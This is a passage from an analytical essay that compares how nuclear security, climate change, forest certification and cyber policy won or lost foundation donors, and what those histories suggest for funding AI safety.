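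The reply is convincing about who pays for this work, but less convincing about the work's effects. The 2020 evaluation found that grantees' ideas reached congressional staff and several government departments, but had little influence on the president's closest officials, who made the key decisions. Independent analysis can achieve little for years, even when it is scarce. The case for funding it relies on rare moments like November 1991, when senators wanted analysis that was already prepared.

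### What carries over to AI risk

AI safety depends on its main funder more than nuclear security ever seems to have depended on MacArthur. Coefficient Giving supplied about 72% of AI safety funding in 2025, while MacArthur supplied between a third and 45% of nuclear security funding. If Coefficient had left that year, the other funders would have had to give 3.6 times as much as they did to keep total funding the same.

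Individuals will probably matter in AI safety funding too. MacArthur's nuclear programme began with a committed trustee and lost its place at the foundation soon after its director left, although a nuclear war would have been just as terrible as before. A mainstream foundation, perhaps even MacArthur, which now funds public-interest AI through Humanity AI, could start funding AI safety because of one committed person and stop just as suddenly.

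Deadlines are another shared problem, though mostly for work on laws and treaties. A foundation that gave itself five years to help bring about a treaty on dangerous AI would depend on whoever was in office during those years, as MacArthur did. Technical research depends less on governments, because an AI company can adopt a better safety test without waiting for a treaty.

Other parts of this history were specific to the Cold War. The foundations began funding nuclear security when two superpowers were openly threatening each other, and their trustees' interest faded after the Soviet Union collapsed. Public concern about AI is still rising, and no single event is likely to persuade donors that the danger has passed. The Nunn-Lugar law also depended on a rival government wanting help to secure and dismantle its weapons. AI companies and the countries that host them are competing to build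 more capable systems, so few would probably accept an offer to pay for dismantling those systems.

A nuclear analyst who loses a grant may have to leave the field, whereas many AI safety researchers could get jobs at AI companies. They could continue some of their work there, but they would no longer be independent of the companies whose systems they study.

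## How climate change and other causes won mainstream donors

Climate change gained donors while nuclear security was losing them. Foundation giving to limit climate change rose from about $210 million in 2007 to about $6 billion in 2024. Climate change initially had some of the same disadvantages as AI safety, because the worst harm was decades away and the people who understood it were mostly scientists and policy specialists.

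### Early grants and a shared plan

The Rockefeller Brothers Fund, a family foundation in New York, was interested in climate change from the 1980s, but its board did not move most of the money in its sustainable development programme to the subject until 2005. From then until 2010, the fund spent $43.6 million through the programme, including $38.5 million on fighting global warming.

In 1991 three other foundations, Pew, MacArthur and the Rockefeller Foundation (which is separate from the family fund), pooled their money to set up the Energy Foundation, which would make grants for them. Nisbet (2018) explains in *Strategic philanthropy in the post-Cap-and-Trade years* that its staff backed policies that would move markets towards renewable energy and efficiency. They relied on scientific evidence and economic benefits to persuade politicians and business leaders. The Energy Foundation takes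 credit for renewable energy mandates in dozens of American states.

This approach fitted how foundations usually gave money. *Foundation Funding of the Environmental Movement* (2017) examined grants to environmental groups from 1961 to 2000 and found that foundations favoured older, mainstream organisations that avoided protest.

Six foundations, including Hewlett and Packard, paid for a common plan, California Environmental Associates' *Design to Win* (2007). The consultants interviewed officials at 28 mostly American foundations about their spending on climate change, which came to about $210 million a year, compared with $3.2 billion for health, according to Global Energy Monitor's *Design to Win*. The plan called for foundations to raise this to more than $600 million a year within a decade. It also estimated how much particular policies could cut global emissions, so a board could see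 what its money was supposed to achieve.

### ClimateWorks and the defeat of 2010

The following year the Hewlett, Packard and McKnight foundations created the ClimateWorks Foundation to carry out the plan and together committed more than $1.1 billion. Hewlett's $500 million was the largest grant in its history, according to the Hewlett Foundation's *ClimateWorks Pursues Sound Economics*.

Inside Philanthropy's *Once the “800-Pound Gorilla,” ClimateWorks Charts a New Course* (2020) reports that the foundation, then new, paid the consultancy McKinsey nearly $45 million, mainly to develop a strategy. The strategy divided the world into six regions and the economy into five sectors, with an estimate of the possible emission cuts for each of the 30 combinations. Staff called this grid the "Sudoku". The aim was to cut emissions by 30 billion tonnes by 2030.

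The grid could not show whether governments would cooperate. Larry Kramer, who became Hewlett's president in 2012, said the founders had assumed that governments "were ready to do something about climate" and needed only technical help and a place to pool money (quoted in Devex's *Hewlett Foundation's outgoing chief reflects on social justice legacy*). ClimateWorks put a great deal into seeking an international agreement at the 2009 Copenhagen summit and an American cap-and-trade law, which would have limited total emissions and let companies trade permits to emit. The summit ended without a binding deal, and the Senate never voted on the bill.

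Many analysts blamed the bill's failure on the funders' choice of grantees. By Nisbet's count, the foundations that followed *Design to Win* gave out more than $368 million between 2008 and 2011, and 25 groups received over half of it. Nearly all were professional national organisations that negotiated in Washington, and very little money went to local organising. Libertarian-leaning foundations had given more than $550 million during the 2000s to conservative and free-market groups that opposed most regulation. Activists from the Tea Party, a conservative grassroots movement, helped press senators from swing states to stop supporting the bill. Local climate groups might have countered that pressure, but nobody can know whether they would have saved the bill.

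Hewlett and Packard commissioned a 64-page case study of ClimateWorks' first years. It found that the organisation had an unclear structure, listened too little and failed to attract other funders. Its lead author, Gayle Peterson, called ClimateWorks "a billion-dollar bet that went bust". The study itself was more favourable, describing the effort as both "brilliant" and "an epic failure", according to Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Foundations Are Losing the Fight Against Climate Change*.

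### Growth after the defeat

Climate philanthropy nevertheless kept growing. In November 2012 about 20 people from the three founding funders met at Hewlett to decide what to do next. Their meetings became the Funders Table, which had members from about 20 institutions by 2020. ClimateWorks stopped trying to bring every funder into one strategy. Instead, it built a database of who was funding what, hosted groups on subjects such as clean transport, and paid for work that other funders had missed.

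By 2020 it had nearly 40 backers, including Ford, MacArthur and Bloomberg Philanthropies. It had launched a separate organisation, the Climate Leadership Initiative, to give wealthy donors free advice. Kramer said many of them wanted to help without building a large organisation of their own.

The table gives the main estimates of funding for mitigation, meaning work to limit climate change rather than adapt to it.

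| Year | Foundations ($ billion) | Foundations and individuals ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 0.2 | |
| 2015 | about 0.85 | |
| 2019 | 1.7 | 5–9 |
| 2020 | 2.3 | |
| 2021 | 3.4 | |
| 2022 | 4.2 | 7.8–12.8 |
| 2023 | 4.8 | 9.3–15.8 |
| 2024 | 6.0 | 11.7–18.4 |

The foundation figures for 2019–2023 come from *Funding trends 2024* (Esmaeili, Janik and colleagues, 2024), and the 2024 figure comes from *Giving to climate change mitigation has doubled since 2020* (Menon and Dooley, 2026). Foundation giving grew by about 19% a year from 2007 to 2019 and by about 29% a year from 2019 to 2024. The early rate is probably too high, because the 2007 figure covers mostly American foundations while the later ones cover the world. Totals that include individuals are much less certain. *Foundations and Big Donors Gave at Least $5 Billion Worldwide* (Chronicle of Philanthropy, 2020) reports an estimate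 of $3.4 billion to $7 billion for individual giving in 2019.

ClimateWorks' *Funding trends 2026* (2026) puts climate mitigation at about 2.1% of all philanthropic giving in 2024, above 2% for the first time. That share seems to be based on the top of the estimated range for climate giving. Esmaeili and colleagues estimated all giving in 2023 at $885 billion. If the 2024 total was similar, the top of the range ($18.4 billion) would be 2.1% of it, but the bottom ($11.7 billion) would be only 1.3%. Climate giving has clearly grown, but it may not have passed 2% yet. Early signs suggest it held steady or rose in 2025.

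It is hard to say how much of this growth ClimateWorks caused. The ten warmest years on record all fell in the decade to 2024, and donors had floods and heatwaves to respond to. A youth-led protest movement grew in the late 2010s, and several very rich people began giving on a large scale. In 2020 MacKenzie Scott, the former wife of Amazon's founder, announced $125 million for climate work.

Foundation giving for climate work about doubled between 2015 and 2019, even though Donald Trump, who had called climate change a hoax, won the presidency in 2016. In 2018 MacArthur and 28 other foundations pledged $4 billion. Trump has also called the idea of AI taking over the world a hoax, but the climate case suggests that such attacks need not scare mainstream foundations away from a cause they already understand.

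Coefficient Giving has argued that AI safety needs more money partly because climate work received about 20 times as much. The number of donors may be a more useful comparison. AI safety is expected to receive $1.8 billion in 2026, close to what foundations gave for climate mitigation in 2019, but over half of it will probably come from Coefficient.

### Whether a few foundations narrowed the strategy

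Matthew Nisbet, a communication scholar, argues that climate funders united around too narrow an approach. They treated climate change as a pollution problem that carbon prices and renewable energy could solve, and spent little on nuclear power, carbon capture, helping people adapt or questions of fairness. In his 2019 essay "Sciences, Publics, Politics", published in *Issues in Science and Technology*, he wrote that funders had promoted this way of thinking among advocates and experts who otherwise had little connection. He also objected that unelected foundation leaders were gaining power over climate policy.

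Some earlier critics went further, alleging that grantees who questioned the Energy Foundation's aims were warned they might lose their funding. But when Delfin and Tang analysed grants from the Energy Foundation, Packard, Hewlett and others in 2007, they found that these funders supported local activists as well as centrist national groups, and a variety of strategies.

Two funders responded to Nisbet in *Climate Philanthropy*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, and both agreed that the strategy had been too narrow. Rachel Pritzker, who runs the Pritzker Innovation Fund, said groups working on advanced nuclear power, carbon removal and reflecting sunlight were "deeply underfunded". But she thought Nisbet overstated the foundations' power, because they often follow their grantees' priorities. The Green New Deal, an ambitious set of proposals for climate and jobs, had shaken up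 the debate without money from big philanthropy.

Jorgen Thomsen, MacArthur's climate director, pointed out that the sums were small. The world needed to invest about $2.4 trillion a year in energy, roughly 600 times the whole $4 billion pledge. Fossil fuel producers, airlines and electricity companies had also outspent environmental groups and their allies ten to one on lobbying over American climate laws.

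Thomsen's figures show that foundations cannot pay for the energy transition or outspend industry, but Nisbet was mainly concerned with their influence on other advocates. Foundations can have a lot of that influence with little money if most advocates depend on them. Pritzker's reply is more persuasive, since people outside the funders' circle did launch a rival plan.

The strategy also widened. Nisbet reviewed 2,502 grants made by 19 foundations between 2011 and 2015 and found more money going to states and cities, poor and minority communities, and campaigns against fossil fuels. Renewables and energy efficiency still received nearly a quarter of the money. From 2019 to 2023, carbon removal received $830 million, about 5% of all known foundation funding for mitigation.

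Kramer's account suggests how the original planners missed such options. ClimateWorks first asked how to cut emissions most by 2030, which favours technologies that are ready to use. When it asked how to reach net zero emissions by 2050, he said, "all sorts of things suddenly popped up". Several independent planners would have been more likely to ask both questions at the start.

According to the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can Climate Change Be Stopped*, critics, many of them environmental leaders of colour, say ClimateWorks still prefers technocratic solutions to local campaigns against fossil fuels. A funder can be too narrow in more than one way, since Pritzker wanted more technologies and these critics want more activism.

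### How foundations built a market for certified wood

Forest certification is a smaller success, in which foundations helped create a market. Independent inspectors check that a forest's owner logs it responsibly, and the wood can then carry a label. The Forest Stewardship Council, an international nonprofit, approves the inspectors.

MacArthur gave $100,000 in 1992 to establish an international body to monitor certification. The MacArthur Foundation's *Forest Stewardship Council* lists further grants through 1999 that bring the total to about $900,000. Korten, a programme officer at the Ford Foundation, invited a colleague from Pew to an early meeting of groups interested in the idea. The colleague asked the groups whether they wanted to sell to a small group of consumers or change how Americans harvested most of their timber. They chose the larger aim, and Korten concluded that Ford would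 need partners, according to Candid's *Managing a Funder Collaborative*. She found allies at MacArthur and the Rockefeller Brothers Fund.

The foundations supported both the supply of labelled wood and the demand for it. Rockefeller Brothers Fund's *Sustainable Forestry* describes grants to develop standards and approve certifiers, which created the supply, and efforts to interest companies in buying the wood. Both were needed, because forest owners will not pay for inspections if nobody wants the label, and shops cannot stock labelled wood unless owners produce it. In 2001 Ford gave the council $5 million to expand over five years, according to GreenBiz's *Forest Stewards in the Green* (2001). That was more than five times what MacArthur had given during the 1990s.

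The sociologist Tim Bartley studied this history in *How Foundations Shape Social Movements* (2007). Scholars had mostly asked whether foundations tame movements by funding moderate groups and withholding money from radical ones. Bartley argued that foundations can also steer a movement by building a new field of work and drawing in groups with different aims. An organisation that would have preferred to ban logging in old forests might join a certification project because it offered money, partners and a place in the discussion. Joining would change its members' daily work without requiring them to change their beliefs.

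This kind of steering can be useful, as when the certification label gave environmental groups and timber companies something to agree on. It can also leave other options without support. Because certification is voluntary, it has the least effect on owners who log most destructively and don't want to join.

A mainstream foundation could try something similar with AI by paying for independent auditors and helping hospitals and schools demand audits before they buy. That might work for ordinary product faults, but it would not cover a dangerous model that a company uses only internally, because such a model has no customers to demand an audit.

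### The Hewlett Cyber Initiative

The Hewlett Foundation's Cyber Initiative, which ran from 2014 to the end of 2023, is a closer comparison for AI than climate change or logging, neither of which is an emerging technology. Governments and companies were already spending heavily on computer security, but few people understood both the technology and public policy. Hewlett wanted to train more people who did and give them places to work.

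Hewlett's cybersecurity initiative began with $20 million over five years. Within months Hewlett added $15 million each for MIT, Stanford and Berkeley, according to Inside Philanthropy's *It's the One Big Foundation Taking on Cybersecurity Threats*. It later extended the programme by five years. In total it spent $163.6 million, with $157 million going to 344 grants and $6.6 million to contracts. The average was about $16 million a year, similar to what MacArthur once gave to nuclear security.

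Informing Change's *Hewlett Cyber Initiative Summative Evaluation* (2023) reports that Hewlett had a significant effect on the cyber policy field. More students enrolled in cyber policy courses at the universities it funded, and other universities started their own. Journalists wrote about the subject more accurately. Hewlett's money also helped create new groups at think tanks. But employers still wanted few graduates with this training.

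The evidence comes largely from people connected to the initiative, since Hewlett commissioned the evaluation and the interviewees were its staff, grantees, consultants and fellow funders. Hewlett acknowledged another difficulty in *Marking the end of the Cyber Initiative*, where it asked whether it had created a wave of interest in cyber policy or only ridden one, and answered that it "did both".

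Hewlett planned from the start to leave and hoped to attract other funders who would continue the work. The published record does not show that they did. Informing Change expected the university programmes to last, but in October 2023 it could not tell whether the think tanks and other nonprofits would have enough money after Hewlett left. In its closing statement, Hewlett predicted that the field would "persist and thrive" but named no successor.

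Some of the people Informing Change interviewed thought Hewlett had discouraged other foundations by starting so large, and that more would have joined if Hewlett had approached them as partners early on. A foundation that sees $45 million go to three universities may well conclude that the field does not need its $500,000. Other interviewees defended the approach because few foundations will risk money on work whose results are uncertain and hard to measure, so one had to go first.

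ClimateWorks also failed to attract other funders while it dominated its field, and attracted many more after it gave up that role. These two cases are inconclusive because they rest largely on participants' opinions, but they give Coefficient a reason to bring in partners when it plans a programme as well as when it needs money for one.

The cyber case also suggests that meeting foundations' usual tests is not enough to attract many donors. Cyberattack meets most of those tests, and plenty of organisations wanted the money. Hewlett Foundation's *The Cyber Initiative* counts more than 100 grantees over the decade. Yet few other foundations wanted to fund this work, and Hewlett remained one of the few large donors.

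### Elite projects and mass movements

Campos and Schiff offer another explanation for why some causes spread. Activists presented climate change and animal welfare early on as social problems, which gave ordinary people ways to act, such as protesting, eating less meat or calling their representatives. AI safety remained a technical project led by experts and funded by a few wealthy donors. Campos and Schiff think a broader base of supporters would make the field less vulnerable to the loss of a donor such as Sam Bankman-Fried.

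The career of Henry Spira, an animal welfare campaigner whom Peter Singer described in *Ethics Into Action* (1998), shows what activists can do with few resources. Spira put public pressure on companies such as Revlon and McDonald's through targeted advertisements and demonstrations, while talking regularly with their employees about what the companies could change. The threat to the companies' reputations gave him bargaining power, which he used in the talks to secure specific improvements.

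Some movements also benefit from a "radical flank", activists whose demands make moderates look reasonable and so easier to negotiate with. But radicals can instead discredit the whole movement, and researchers still disagree about when each effect occurs.

AI safety groups would find Spira's method difficult because many people in the field are friends or former colleagues of people at the AI companies. These ties make it easy to talk to the companies but awkward to threaten them publicly. Campos and Schiff also describe this problem.

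The Spira case is better evidence of how to change companies than of how to attract donors. He succeeded without much money, and nothing in the account suggests that foundations were quick to support him afterwards.

The contrast with climate change is also overstated. Activists may have seen it as a social problem, but its main funders treated it as a matter of markets and engineering for about 20 years. Charlotte Pera, who led ClimateWorks from 2012, said in 2020 that describing climate as a distant problem with "technical causes, technical solutions" had made it harder for many funders to get involved. Foundation giving grew fastest after 2019, when the protest movement was already large. This timing fits the view that a mass movement helps bring in donors, but hotter weather and new fortunes came at the same time and could also explain the growth.

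Recent polls show that most Americans are worried about AI, whereas Campos and Schiff, writing earlier, saw little sign that AI safety had reached the general public. But besides public worry, a movement needs members, local groups and people who turn up. Climate campaigners had these in the 2010s, when they brought tens of thousands of protesters to rallies and persuaded students and churchgoers to demand that their institutions sell fossil fuel shares.

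Public concern about AI may also bring money for purposes other than reducing catastrophic risk. Humanity AI's founders cited public worries about the technology, but none of its first awards was for catastrophic risk. A larger movement against AI could easily lead foundations to spend more on jobs, schools and democracy but not on the risk of losing control of AI.

### What came before growth

The table compares three finished or mature cases with AI safety. Its entries are judgements about the period before each field gained, or failed to gain, more donors.

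| Condition | Climate change | Forest certification | Cyber policy | AI safety in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible damage | Yes, and growing | Yes | Yes | A few incidents |
| Shared plan | From 2007 | Yes | Broad aims only | No |
| Lead mainstream foundations | Three | Four | One | None |
| Mass movement | Mostly after 2010 | Existing environmental groups | No | Wide concern, organisation unclear |
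| Government action | Mixed | Little | Heavy spending | Mixed |
| What followed | Many new donors | Larger grants by 2001 | No clear successor by late 2023 | Growth mostly from Coefficient and AI-company wealth |

Climate change and forest certification both had a shared plan and several lead foundations, but these may not be what brought in donors. The two causes are in the table partly because they succeeded, which biases the comparison. If 20 causes each had a plan and a group of lead foundations, and only three grew large, someone who studied only those three would miss the 17 that had the same advantages and failed to grow.

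Cyber policy had visible damage, government attention and a generous lead foundation, but still had no clear replacement for that foundation at the end. These three conditions are evidently not enough by themselves. Cyber policy lacked a mass movement, a specific common goal and a second large funder, but it is impossible to tell from one case which of these mattered. Even nuclear security, which had several lead foundations and a widely recognised danger, lost its largest funder.

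Informing Change's evaluation of the cyber policy field may also have come too early. It came nine years after Hewlett began funding the field, whereas climate foundations were still giving only $210 million a year 16 years after the Energy Foundation opened. A count of cyber policy grants since 2023 would show whether other donors have since begun funding the field.
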